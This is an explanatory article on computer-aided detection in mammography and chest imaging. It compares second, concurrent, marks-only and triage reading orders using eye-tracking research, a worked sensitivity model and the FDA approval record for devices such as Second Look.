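# When detection cues appear: first-reader triage, concurrent reading and second-reader review

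## Why readers miss targets, and where a machine cue can enter

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks places in an image that may contain an abnormality, such as a tumour on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a nodule in a CT scan of the lungs or a polyp in the colon. In most uses a person, whom researchers call the reader, still interprets the image and is responsible for the result. A cue is any signal the software gives, such as a circle around a spot, a score from 1 to 100 or the label "normal".

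The cue can come before anyone has opened the image, while the reader is searching it, or after the reader has reached a judgment. The timing determines whether the software or the reader searches first, and how much of the image the reader searches without prompting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such software, lists timing among the factors that may affect a clinician's performance in its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), along with the appearance and number of the marks and what the clinician knows about the software's purpose.

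### One mammogram, several workflows

A woman who feels well has a routine screening mammogram. It shows a small tumour, faint but visible, near the edge of her left breast.

Without software, a radiologist opens the images, searches them and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found that this took twelve screening radiologists an average of 29 seconds per examination.

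In second reading, the radiologist completes the reading unaided and only then switches on the software's marks. The marks can give the radiologist another chance to report a tumour they passed over, and if the software has left it unmarked, the woman has still had a full human search. Second reading takes longer because the radiologist reviews the marks after a complete reading. The US label for early mammography software prescribed this order.

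In concurrent reading, the marks are visible as soon as the radiologist opens the images, so the radiologist searches the images and checks the marks at the same time. A mark on the tumour may draw the eye there within a second or two. If the tumour has no mark, finding it depends on how thoroughly the radiologist still searches the unmarked areas. The FDA defines concurrent reading a little more loosely, as reading with the output available at any time during the interpretation, which also covers a radiologist who looks at the marks late.

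In marks-only reading, the software searches the images and the radiologist checks only the places it has marked. This could save a good deal of time, but if the software doesn't mark a tumour, the radiologist won't look at that part of the breast.

Triage software scores the whole mammography examination before anyone reads it. The score may move the examination up or down the queue, determine whether one or two readers see it (screening trials have tested this use), or clear it with no human reading. FDA treats triage software as a separate class of device and does not cover it in its guidance on detection marks.

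The term "first reader" is confusing because it is used for two of these workflows. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a statement of the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, uses it for marks-only reading and notes that no such system was then licensed for clinical use. Other authors use it for triage software, since the software scores the image before a person sees it. The risks differ because a marks-only reader opens every examination but inspects only parts of it, while after triage a reader gets either the whole examination or none of it.

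Second reading by software differs from double reading, in which two people read the same images independently. The two are alternatives to some extent, and FDA accepts double reading by two clinicians as a possible comparison for a second-reader device. They can also be combined. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak, 2026) describes a workflow in which the software replaces the second person whenever it agrees with the first, so another person reads only the disputed cases. In another, two people read as usual, and an arbitrator looks again if both decide against recall but the software flags the case.

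### Three kinds of miss

If the radiologist does not report the tumour, whether a mark would have helped depends on why. The standard classification of misses comes from Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, who in the 1970s recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules and used the recordings to classify the missed nodules.

In a search miss, the reader's eyes never reach the target. In a recognition miss, they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision miss, the reader looks at it for some time, or returns to it, but does not report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives thresholds for classifying missed nodules. A gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away) counted as looking at it, and 600 milliseconds separated a recognition miss from a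 decision miss. About 30% of the misses were search misses, 25% recognition misses and 45% decision misses, so clinicians had looked at about 70% of the nodules they failed to report.

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, summarises the traditional view that misses in bone, breast and lung images fall into roughly equal thirds. These shares are uncertain. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in images with several targets, a single cut-off in milliseconds may misclassify misses because different abnormalities take different times to recognise.

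The mix of misses also changes with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of work on image stacks, reports few decision misses in CT lung cancer screening. In virtual fly-throughs of the colon, most misses were recognition misses and almost none were search misses. In breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin X-ray slices, search and recognition misses were about equally common for tiny calcium deposits, but recognition misses predominated for masses.

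Lung CT offers the clearest evidence of search misses. In an eye-tracking experiment by Rubin and colleagues, reported in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists spent an average of 3 minutes 16 seconds on a scan and searched 26.7% of the lung tissue. Depending on the radiologist, between 14 and 71 of the 157 nodules never came within the region around the gaze. Radiologists almost never detected a nodule without looking near it, as 990 of the 992 correct detections lay within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked.

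Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, point out that experts look at less of an image than novices do. They are mostly right to, just as people looking for a pepper grinder are right not to search the kitchen floor. But people have little idea where they have looked. In one experiment, observers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. A reader who has not searched a region will therefore have trouble noticing the omission.

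If the software has found the target, a mark can correct a search miss almost by definition, because it supplies the location, which is all the reader lacked. It probably helps with recognition misses too, since it gives the reader a reason to go back and look longer.

Decision misses are harder to correct with a cue, because the reader has already examined the spot and judged it harmless, and a mark alone adds only that the software found it suspicious. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) gave radiologists 300 film mammograms, 66 of them with cancers that clinics had missed. The software reduced errors, but the radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts. An earlier account of the research, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, reports that they dismissed 70% of the correct marks, believing the findings benign.

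Those cancers had already been missed in one clinical reading, so 70% overstates the rate for ordinary cancers. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that in CADET II, a British screening trial, a single reader with CAD recalled 160 of 201 women with cancer. The reader still ignored a correct mark in 16 of the 41 women who were not recalled.

However, a prompt to reconsider can work. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski circled the places on a chest X-ray where a reader's gaze had rested for more than a second, then let the reader look again. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a scoping review, reports a gain of 16%, while a second look without circles brought no gain. One plausible reason for the contrast with CAD is that readers of that era had learned to dismiss its many false marks and dismissed true ones along with them.

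Another remedy is to change what the cue contains. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) describes a workstation that shows nothing until the reader clicks on a suspicious place. If the software has a finding there, its malignancy score appears. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues) compared this design with ordinary prompts. On a measure of how well readers located malignant masses, they scored 0.57 unaided, no better with prompts, and 0.62 with scores on request, according to Medical Xpress (2013). The design is meant to help readers judge places they have noticed. It cannot prevent search misses, because readers don't click on places they haven't noticed. Whether AI information should appear when a case opens or only on request is still unsettled, and in 2025 the Radiological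 Society of North America (RSNA) reported that Gommers and colleagues were running further studies on the question.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Four numbers describe how a reader performs on a screened population. The table uses invented but realistic counts for 10,000 women, with cancer in 6 of every 1,000.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 51 | 497 | 548 |
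| Not recalled | 9 | 9,443 | 9,452 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of women who have cancer, here 60 of 10,000, or 0.6%. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, here 51 of 60, or 85%. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader clears, here 9,443 of 9,940, or 95%. The recall rate is the share of all women called back, with or without cancer, here 5.5%. Accuracy is not useful for a target this rare, because a reader who cleared every woman without looking at her images would be right 99.4% of the time.

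The table also shows that a cue can help readers find at most nine more cancers in 10,000 examinations. Nishikawa made a similar point in remarks that AuntMinnie reported, saying that CAD can affect only the cancers that radiologists would otherwise miss, out of about five per 1,000 women screened. If marks help readers find three of the nine, sensitivity rises from 85% to 90%. But if false marks also lower specificity by one percentage point, the clinic recalls 99 more healthy women, or 33 for each extra cancer found.

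### Testing many readers on many cases

With so few missed cancers for a cue to catch, a trial in a working clinic needs a very large number of women. Most comparisons of reading orders therefore come from laboratory experiments called multi-reader, multi-case studies. Researchers collect old images whose true status is known from biopsy or later follow-up, and several readers interpret the same images under each condition, for example with and without marks. In the strongest version, every reader reads every case. Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms twice, for a total of 3,600 readings. The analysis has to allow for chance in the selection of both radiologists and images, since different ones would have given somewhat different results.

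Readers usually decide whether to recall and also rate their suspicion on a finer scale. Researchers use the ratings to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of normal cases recalled as the threshold for recall moves from strict to lax. The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, this area rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI support. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.06).

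A study of concurrent reading has to separate the effect of the marks from the effect of practice. FDA suggests a cross-over design, in which readers first read half the cases with marks and half without, then swap the halves after at least four weeks to let their memories of the cases fade. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that three radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer per chest X-ray when boxes marked the nodules. But the session with boxes always came first, so some of that delay may be due to unfamiliarity with the task.

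Studies of second reading usually use a sequential design, in which the reader records an unaided judgment, sees the marks, and records another judgment in the same sitting. This removes day-to-day variation, but FDA describes two problems with it. Readers have had more time by the second judgment, which may improve it even if the marks don't help. Readers who know that help is coming may also report less on the first pass, which inflates the gain. FDA suggests ending a random fraction of cases after the unaided judgment, without telling readers in advance which ones. Because studies of concurrent reading use a different design, a larger gain for second reading in one study than for concurrent reading in another does not show that second reading is better.

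Researchers also enrich the case mix to get enough cancers. Half of the mammograms that Gommers and colleagues used showed cancer, about 80 times the share in the table above. Unaided, their readers made 735 correct recalls and 99 false ones, so 88% of recalls were correct. At the same sensitivity and specificity, about 4% of recalls would be correct among 10,000 screened women.

Specificity depends on which images are chosen. Their unaided readers cleared 89% of the normal mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in a 2026 Nottingham study with ten readers and 60 cases, unaided readers cleared 21% of the normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked. Those images evidently misled both people and software. FDA permits "stress tests" with unusually hard cases but advises against choosing cases by how the software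 performed on them.

Readers may also behave differently when targets are common. In a comment published by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe noted that miss rates rise as prevalence falls, and put prevalence in North American screening at about 0.4%. Laboratory readers soon learn that cancers are frequent in the test set, and they know that no patient depends on their answers. Their sensitivity therefore poorly predicts sensitivity in a clinic. Comparing two reading orders on the same enriched set is safer because both share the distortion. But this still assumes that readers treat a mark the same way when one image in two contains a cancer as when one in 170 does.

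## How the order of reading changes the chance of a miss

The same reader with the same software can miss different numbers of tumours depending on when the marks appear. A simple arithmetic model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how. It starts with images that contain a target and adds false alarms later.

### A model of four workflows

Suppose 1,000 mammograms each contain one tumour. A reader working alone finds 800 of the tumours, so the reader's unaided sensitivity, *h*, is 0.80. The software marks 850. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the software is just as likely to mark a tumour the reader misses as one the reader finds.

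| | Software marks it | Software does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone finds it | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Reader alone misses it | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Marks can help only with the 170 tumours that the software marks and the reader would miss alone, a share *q* = 0.17 of all tumours. A reader who relies on the marks may miss the 120 tumours that the reader would find alone but the software leaves unmarked, a share *p* = 0.12.

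Two more numbers describe how the marks affect the reader. Acceptance, *a* (say 0.6), is the chance that a correct mark leads the reader to report a tumour they had missed. Loss of search, *d* (say 0.2), is the share of the 120 unmarked tumours the reader would otherwise find but misses by searching less when marks are visible.

In second reading, the reader keeps all 800 finds and accepts 60% of the 170 useful marks, which adds 102. Sensitivity is *h* + *qa*, or 0.902.

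In concurrent reading, the reader gains the same 102 detections but loses 24 of the 120 unmarked detections, so sensitivity is *h* + *qa* − *pd*, or 0.878.

In marks-only reading, the reader loses all 120. Sensitivity is *h* + *qa* − *p*, or 0.782.

When triage is followed by unaided reading, the reader sees no marks, so the software can't raise sensitivity in this model. Sensitivity is *h*, the reader's unaided sensitivity, minus the chance that the software discards a target the reader would have found. If *h* is 0.8 and the software discards 3% of 1,000 images with tumours, the reader would have found 24 of those 30 tumours, so sensitivity falls to 0.776. The reason to use triage is to save time.

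Concurrent reading misses more than unaided reading when *pd* exceeds *qa*. With these numbers, the reader would have to lose 85% of the unmarked finds (*d* = 0.85) before the marks did net harm. The threshold depends heavily on how many of the useful marks the reader accepts. If the reader accepts only 30%, roughly the rate for the clinically missed cancers in the study by Nishikawa and colleagues, the threshold drops to about 0.43.

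Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* gives the textbook rules for combining two tests, which set the limits of the model. Under an "or" rule, the result is positive if either test is positive. Second reading follows this rule if the reader accepts every useful mark, and its sensitivity is then 0.97. Under an "and" rule, both tests must be positive. Marks-only reading follows this rule if the marks never change the reader's judgment, which gives a sensitivity of 0.68.

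Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, built a more general model for mammography. They doubted that readers keep an unaided search separate from a later check of the marks, even when told to. So they used two miss rates, one for cancers the software marks and one for cancers it doesn't, and weighted each by how often it applies. In the worked example above, the concurrent reader misses 8% of marked tumours and 36% of unmarked ones.

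If those two rates stay fixed, better software can't reduce the overall miss rate below the rate for marked cancers. In the worked example, the reader would still miss 8% of tumours even if the software marked every one.

Strigini and colleagues also showed that the benefit of improving the software depends on which cancers it gets better at marking. In their invented example, 90% of cancers are easy and 10% difficult, and readers miss 18.9% overall. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on the easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on the difficult ones lowers it to 17.1%. Marks help little with easy cancers, lowering readers' miss rate from 18% to 14%, but they lower it from 90% to 40% for difficult ones.

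### Shared blind spots

In practice, the reader's and the software's errors are unlikely to be independent, since a faint tumour behind dense tissue is hard for both to detect. Suppose the reader still finds 800 tumours and the software still marks 850, but they miss the same 100 tumours, rather than the same 30. Then *q* falls to 0.10 and *p* to 0.05.

| Tumours reported per 1,000 | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
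|---|---|---|
| Unaided reading | 800 | 800 |
| Second reading | 902 | 860 |
| Concurrent reading | 878 | 850 |
| Marks-only reading | 782 | 810 |
| Triage, then unaided reading | 776 | 790 |

Marks help less because the software now marks fewer of the tumours that the reader misses. They also do less harm, because the reader would have missed most of the tumours in unmarked areas anyway, so searching those areas less adds few misses. The table's triage figures are based on the assumption that the 30 discarded tumours are among the 150 the software would leave unmarked, of which the reader now finds only a third.

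With totals fixed, each extra tumour that both the reader and the software miss takes one from *q* and one from *p*, so the difference between *q* and *p* stays equal to the software's sensitivity minus the reader's, here 0.05. When the software is more sensitive than the reader, overlap makes heavy reliance on marks safer relative to unaided reading. In this example, even marks-only reading finds more tumours than unaided reading, and concurrent reading does no worse than unaided reading however much the reader's own search declines. But overlap lowers the best available result, from second reading, by 42 tumours per 1,000.

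Studies that run software on old mammograms and compare its output with the original reports can measure *q* and *p*. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for 454 women who had developed cancer in the second breast. Radiologists and software both detected 205 of the cancers, the software alone detected 66 (*q* = 0.15), and the radiologists alone detected 38 (*p* = 0.08). Both missed the other 145. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 85, and *q* and *p* would have been 0.28 and 0.22.

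Some of those 145 cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram. Doctors found many of the cancers in the study by ultrasound or other means, and when a cancer didn't show on mammography, Jung and colleagues analysed the most recent mammogram from the preceding year. Changing the reading order can't help anyone find a cancer that isn't in the image, but these cancers still count as shared misses.

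Kwon, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, tested software from the same company on 89,855 Korean women, 143 of whom had cancer. The radiologists and the software both detected 79 cancers, the radiologists alone detected 21, and the software alone detected 17. Both missed the remaining 26, compared with about 14 expected if their misses were independent. The radiologists were slightly more sensitive than the software, so *p* (0.15) exceeds *q* (0.12). If readers accepted 60% of useful marks, concurrent reading would detect fewer cancers than unaided reading once readers missed about half of the unmarked cancers they would have found unaided. With the values from Jung and colleagues, concurrent reading would not detect fewer even if readers missed all of those cancers. The study by Kwon, Chang and colleagues probably overstates the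 software's sensitivity, because it counted a high score in either breast as a detection whether or not the score pointed to the cancer.

Even so, the software and human readers miss some different cancers, and the kinds they miss differ. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that only the software or only the screening readers had missed. Those the software missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the readers missed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, seven of the eight cancers that the software missed appeared as a mass, compared with seven of the 15 that at least one human first reader missed. These numbers are small, but they suggest that software could be more useful if developers trained it on the kinds of cancer that people miss, even if that made it somewhat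 less sensitive overall.

A missing mark should also reassure the reader less when the reader and the software tend to miss the same tumours. If their errors are independent, 30 tumours in 1,000 go undetected by both, compared with 100 if their errors overlap. When neither has found anything, a reader who treats the software as an independent check will be too confident that the image is clear. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. It separates the benefit of machine advice into the information the advice adds and a penalty for using that information badly.

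### A less careful first pass

The formula for second reading assumes that readers search as thoroughly before seeing the software's marks as they would without the software, which may not be true. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, asked 52 non-experts to look for clusters of calcifications in 100 synthetic images, with and without marks appearing after their first search. Eye tracking of 48 of them showed that they covered significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than when they expected no marks. However, they did not find significantly fewer of the unmarked targets, so the reduced coverage may have had little effect on detection.

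Suppose a careless first pass misses a share *s* of the 800 tumours the reader would normally find unaided. At *s* = 0.05 the reader misses 40 tumours, 34 of them marked and six unmarked. The marks can help recover only the 34. If the reader accepts all of those marks, which is plausible for tumours they would normally have seen, second reading yields 0.896. If they accept only 60%, it yields about 0.882, still slightly above concurrent reading. At 60% acceptance, second reading would lose its advantage if *s* were a little over 0.06.

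The model also estimates how much sequential studies can inflate the apparent gain, a problem FDA warns of. With 60% acceptance, reports rise from 760 before the marks are shown to 882 after, an apparent gain of 122, but the gain over a proper unaided reading is only 82.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found evidence against the model's use of the same acceptance for both orders. Twenty students with no medical training searched mammograms, one in ten of which contained a cancer. They missed 6% of correctly marked cancers when the marks appeared with the image and 11% when the marks appeared after a first answer. One of Kunar's explanations is that people stick to a judgment they have already made. Overall, the students still missed fewer cancers when the marks came later (21% against 29%), because they missed fewer when a mark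 pointed to the wrong place.

That software correctly marked only 60% of the cancers, leaving many unmarked that a distracted reader could miss. With more sensitive software, the difference in acceptance would matter more. In the worked example with independent errors, concurrent reading finds as many targets as second reading if acceptance is 0.74 with marks visible from the start and 0.60 with marks shown later. Second reading can therefore protect the reader's own search and still find fewer targets than concurrent reading.

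### False alarms and the one-way rule

Under a strict second-reading rule, the software's marks can lead the reader to add a finding but never to remove one. The US requirement works this way. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists must not disregard a finding because the software left it unmarked. Sensitivity therefore cannot be lower than on the first pass, and specificity cannot be higher.

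The screened population from the previous section has 60 women with cancer and 9,940 healthy women, and the unaided reader clears 9,443 of the healthy women. If the software puts at least one false mark on the images of 40% of the healthy women cleared, and the reader accepts a false mark in 2% of those cases, there are about 76 more false recalls. In the worked example with independent errors, second reading finds about six more cancers in the same population, so the clinic recalls 12 or 13 more healthy women for each extra cancer found.

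Because the rule works in one direction, even random marks would raise sensitivity if readers acted on some of them. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested software from the early 2000s on mammograms that had been read as negative, from women whose cancers later appeared between screening rounds. With marks, the 19 radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but their recall rate for normal cases also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. For cancers that had left only minimal signs, sensitivity rose from 22.3% to 30.7%, only slightly above the recall rate for normal cases. Recalling 20–25% of all cases at random would have caught almost as many of these cancers.

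If readers may also withdraw reports, they can drop unmarked false alarms, but they may drop correct reports too. In the model, a reader who drops a share *r* of their correct but unmarked finds has a sensitivity of *h* + *qa* − *pr*, which is the formula for concurrent reading with *r* in place of *d*. Showing the marks late therefore protects the reader's own finds only if the reader follows the one-way rule.

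De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues (2012), in *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, scored the same readings under both rules. Six readers, five of them trainees, looked for lung nodules on chest X-rays before and after seeing the computer's marks. In the first half of the study, sensitivity rose from 65% to 69% under the add-only rule, and specificity fell from 79% to 76%. When withdrawals also counted, sensitivity with the marks was 66% and specificity was 80%. No change from unaided reading was statistically significant, but the directions match the model.

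### What experiments must measure

| Quantity | What researchers need to record |
|---|---|
| Unaided sensitivity (*h*) | Readings in a separate session, with no marks to follow |
| Useful marks and unmarked finds (*q*, *p*) | Whether the software marks the exact location of each target, set against the unaided readings |
| Acceptance (*a*) | The share of marked targets missed unaided that the reader then reports, for each reading order |
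| Loss of search (*d*) | Detection of the same unmarked targets with marks visible and without software |
| First-pass loss (*s*) | First-pass reports compared with the separate unaided readings |
| False alarms | Reports that readers add or withdraw on normal images |
| Triage losses | Discarded targets that readers would have found |

Counting marks on nodules that readers have already found can overstate how often they accept correct marks. The readers in the chest X-ray study dismissed 17% of all correct marks, but that total includes such nodules. De Boo and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted only tumours the readers had missed, and its readers rejected 46 of 59 correct marks.

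Comparing marked targets with unmarked ones is also a misleading way to estimate the effect of marks. Strigini and colleagues point out that readers may do better on marked targets because those are easier for everyone, even if the marks have no influence. Researchers need readings of the same targets with and without marks. They also need to keep the software fixed when they compare reading orders, because *q* and *p* change with the software. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recommends the same for comparisons between kinds of assistance.

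An average over all readers and cases can hide harm to some of them. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, warn that common assessment methods may miss such effects. To look for them, they reanalysed 50 professionals' readings of 180 mammograms, with and without software.

Loss of search is probably the hardest quantity to estimate, because sensitive software leaves few targets unmarked. Applied to a laboratory set with 75 cancers, the number Gommers and colleagues used, the worked example would give only nine cancers that the reader finds unaided and the software leaves unmarked. At *d* = 0.2, a concurrent reader would miss about two of those nine.

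## The second-reader rule for mammography software

Second reading protects the radiologist's own search only if the radiologist finishes that search before looking at the software's marks. When FDA began approving mammography software, it wrote this order into each device's approved use. It approved the first device, R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker, on June 26, 1998. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the computer was to bring marked regions to the radiologist's attention "after the initial reading has been completed". FDA repeated the phrase for two more systems, MammoReader and Second Look, in January 2002. It used the phrase again for a Kodak program in November 2004, as shown in *KODAK MAMMOGRAPHY CAD ENGINE*, an FDA device file republished by the software consultancy Innolitics.

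The order suited the kind of miss that FDA wanted to prevent. FDA (1998) estimated that US screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found. Radiologists had overlooked about half of those 20, and the other half had looked benign. R2's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms suggested that ImageChecker would raise the number found from about 80 to almost 88. FDA's outside advisers backed the device, according to *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet.

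If the marks help only with overlooked cancers, a gain of almost eight means that readers recover nearly eight in ten of them. That seems optimistic, since Nishikawa and colleagues later found that readers accepted few of the marks on clinically missed cancers, although some of those cancers had probably also looked benign.

### Reading with Second Look, step by step

Second Look, from CADx Medical Systems, worked with film. An operator scanned the films, the software searched the digital copy, and a printer produced a sheet with small images of the breasts. On the sheet, rectangles marked possible calcification clusters and ellipses marked possible masses. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) describes how the radiologist was to use it.

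1. Read the films in the conventional way.
2. Decide whether the woman needs a work-up, which means further tests such as extra X-ray views, ultrasound or a biopsy.
3. Only then look at the printout.
4. Go back to the original films and look again at each marked place. If the printout has no marks, no second look is necessary.
5. Decide from the films and the clinical information, not from the printout, whether to add a work-up.

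The last step matters because most marks are false. On its page for the public, *Second Look™*, the FDA also held radiologists to the one-way rule.

iCAD's later *SecondLook Digital for Agfa CR Labeling and User Manual* (2009) keeps the same order for digital images outside the United States. iCAD warned radiologists that 99.6% of marks would fall on normal tissue or benign findings, so a radiologist would check about 250 marks for each one on a cancer. In iCAD's tests the software made between two and three false marks per examination, so those 250 marks would be spread over 100 or more women.

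The manual is less strict than the 2002 procedure about the last step. It allows radiologists to base a work-up decision on the mammograms, the clinical information and the marks, as long as they don't rely on the marks alone. Radiologists would find it hard to follow both this guidance and the manual's warning elsewhere that the presence or absence of a mark should not influence the decision in any manner.

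With the film version, nothing forced the radiologist to read the mammogram before looking at the software's marks. The operator put the printout in the woman's folder before the radiologist opened it, so a radiologist in a hurry could look at the marks first.

### What the approval studies measured

CADx supported its application with two studies, ROSE-1 and ROSE-2. ROSE-1M, the main part of ROSE-1, estimated how many missed cancers the software might have helped radiologists find. Seventeen institutions supplied 377 usable mammograms that radiologists had read as normal or benign, each from a woman whose cancer was detected on a later mammogram within 24 months. Three other radiologists read the old mammograms independently, without knowing the outcome. At least one of them recommended work-up in 313 cases. Two more radiologists, who could see the later mammograms, confirmed that in 177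 of these cases a recommendation matched the place where the cancer later appeared.

The software marked 111 of the 177 cancers (62.7%). No radiologist in ROSE-1M used the marks, so CADx estimated how many a radiologist would have acted on. It weighted each marked cancer by the share of the three-person panel that had picked it out unaided, so a cancer that one member had picked counted as a third. CADx divided the weighted total, 80.3, by 306 mammograms: 242 old ones on which the cancer was visible in hindsight and 64 that the panel had passed and nobody had checked again. This gave a reduction in misses of at least 26.2% (95% confidence interval 21.9% to 30.7%).

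FDA regarded this as a minimum, because panel members might have overlooked cancers that they would have acted on if a mark had shown them where to look. But the panel may also have recommended work-up more readily than radiologists do in a clinic. In 136 of the 313 cases, none of the panel's recommendations pointed to the later cancer. The estimate also implies that radiologists would accept 72% of correct marks. If they accepted only about 30%, as Nishikawa and colleagues found, the reduction would be about 11%.

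ROSE-1 also provides evidence that software and radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. The software marked 85% of the cancers diagnosed at screening in ROSE-1D (791 of 930), but only 62.7% of the missed cancers in ROSE-1M. The MammoReader file, which appears under another product's name in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, shows a similar pattern. Three radiologists examined old and new mammograms from 327 women with cancer. MammoReader marked 74% of the lesions on the old mammograms that all three considered worth a recall, but only 46% of those that one of the three did.

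From this study, the manufacturer estimated that cancer could have been found an average of 14 months earlier in 23% of the women. The FDA noted that the figure might be too high, because the radiologists already knew where the cancer was when they judged the old films.

In ROSE-2, radiologists used the marks. Ten experienced mammographers at five institutions read 3,946 consecutive screening mammograms, first alone and then with the printout of marks. They recommended work-up for 657 women (16.6%) before seeing the printout and 677 (17.2%) after. They estimated that the printout added 20% or less to their reading time in 92% of cases.

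FDA called the increase in work-ups statistically and clinically insignificant, partly because the confidence intervals for the two rates overlapped. That test suits two separate groups of women, but here the same radiologists judged the same films twice, and the second judgment added 20 work-ups, about five per 1,000 women. On its page for the public, FDA acknowledged that the device increases the need for additional X-rays, ultrasound examinations and biopsies, but said the increase was acceptable to medical staff because they also find more cancers.

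MammoReader's test of false alarms seemed to show a larger effect. Ten radiologists each read 300 routine examinations, half with the marks and half without, and learned whether an examination had marks only after finishing the unaided reading. They recalled 18.1% of cases with the marks and 15.1% without (P = 0.03). But each radiologist read different cases in the two conditions, so some of the gap may be due to how the cases happened to be allocated. Three of the ten recalled fewer cases with marks than without. This could not have happened if they had read the same cases in both conditions, because the second-reader rule only allows radiologists to add recalls after seeing the marks.

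The radiologists' own notes suggest a smaller effect. Four of the radiologists recorded a total of nine recalls that they would not have made without the software, or 0.6% of 1,500 readings. This is close to the 0.5% in ROSE-2. The notes were optional, however, and may have left some cases out.

ROSE-2 measured only the number of work-ups, so it did not establish whether the extra ones found cancers. It was also too small to show this. At six cancers per 1,000 women, about 24 of the 3,946 women would have had cancer, and radiologists with a sensitivity of 85% would have missed only three or four of those cancers.

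### The claim about missed lesions

In its 2002 summary, the FDA stated that Second Look does not increase the potential for missed lesions, compared with unaided reading, when radiologists use it as labelled. This reasoning holds if the radiologist reads the films as thoroughly as usual and follows the one-way rule. But none of the approval studies tested whether radiologists would work this way when using the software every day.

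A radiologist who looks at the printout first is not doing second reading, so the claim does not apply. If the radiologist then checks only the marked places, they may find fewer tumours than they would without the software, as in the worked example with independent errors.

The claim also depends on how carefully radiologists do the first reading. They may search less carefully when they know that the software will check after them, as the non-experts did in the eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues. In the worked example, where readers accept 60% of useful marks, second reading would become worse than unaided reading only if readers missed more than about 26% of the tumours they usually find on the first pass. So a slightly careless first pass would probably not cancel the overall benefit, though it could still harm women whose tumours the software did not mark.

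ROSE-2 provides a weak check on whether radiologists report less on the first pass when they know the printout is coming. The same radiologists recommended work-up for 13.3% of women in the months before the study and for 16.6% on the first pass during it, so there is no sign that they did. FDA took the difference as evidence that work-up rates vary more between periods than they change with the software. The radiologists may also have recommended work-up more readily because they were in a study, which would have left fewer additional work-ups for the marks to prompt. The women were different in the two periods, so it isn't possible to distinguish between these explanations from the two rates.

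The approval studies could not show how often radiologists in ordinary clinics read the mammogram before looking at the software's marks, or what happened to cancer detection in those clinics.

### Approval of concurrent reading

FDA's Radiological Devices Panel discussed detection software in March 2008 and November 2009. The panel advised the agency to require manufacturers of mammography software to test both sequential and concurrent reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD*. FDA published draft guidance in October 2009 and the final version in July 2012.

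Four years later, QVCAD became the first device to win FDA's premarket approval for concurrent reading, according to The Cancer Letter's *First computer-aided detection system gets FDA approval* (2016). FDA (2016) approved it on November 9. QVCAD searches three-dimensional breast ultrasound images of women with dense breasts whose mammograms looked normal or benign. It draws coloured circles around suspicious areas and adds an overview image. When the radiologist clicks on a place in the overview, the matching original images open.

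In March 2017, FDA approved PowerLook Tomo Detection, iCAD's software for tomosynthesis. It takes up to five suspicious areas from each stack of slices and blends them into the flat overview image so that they stand out, without drawing circles around them. The radiologist can then go straight to the slices that show them.

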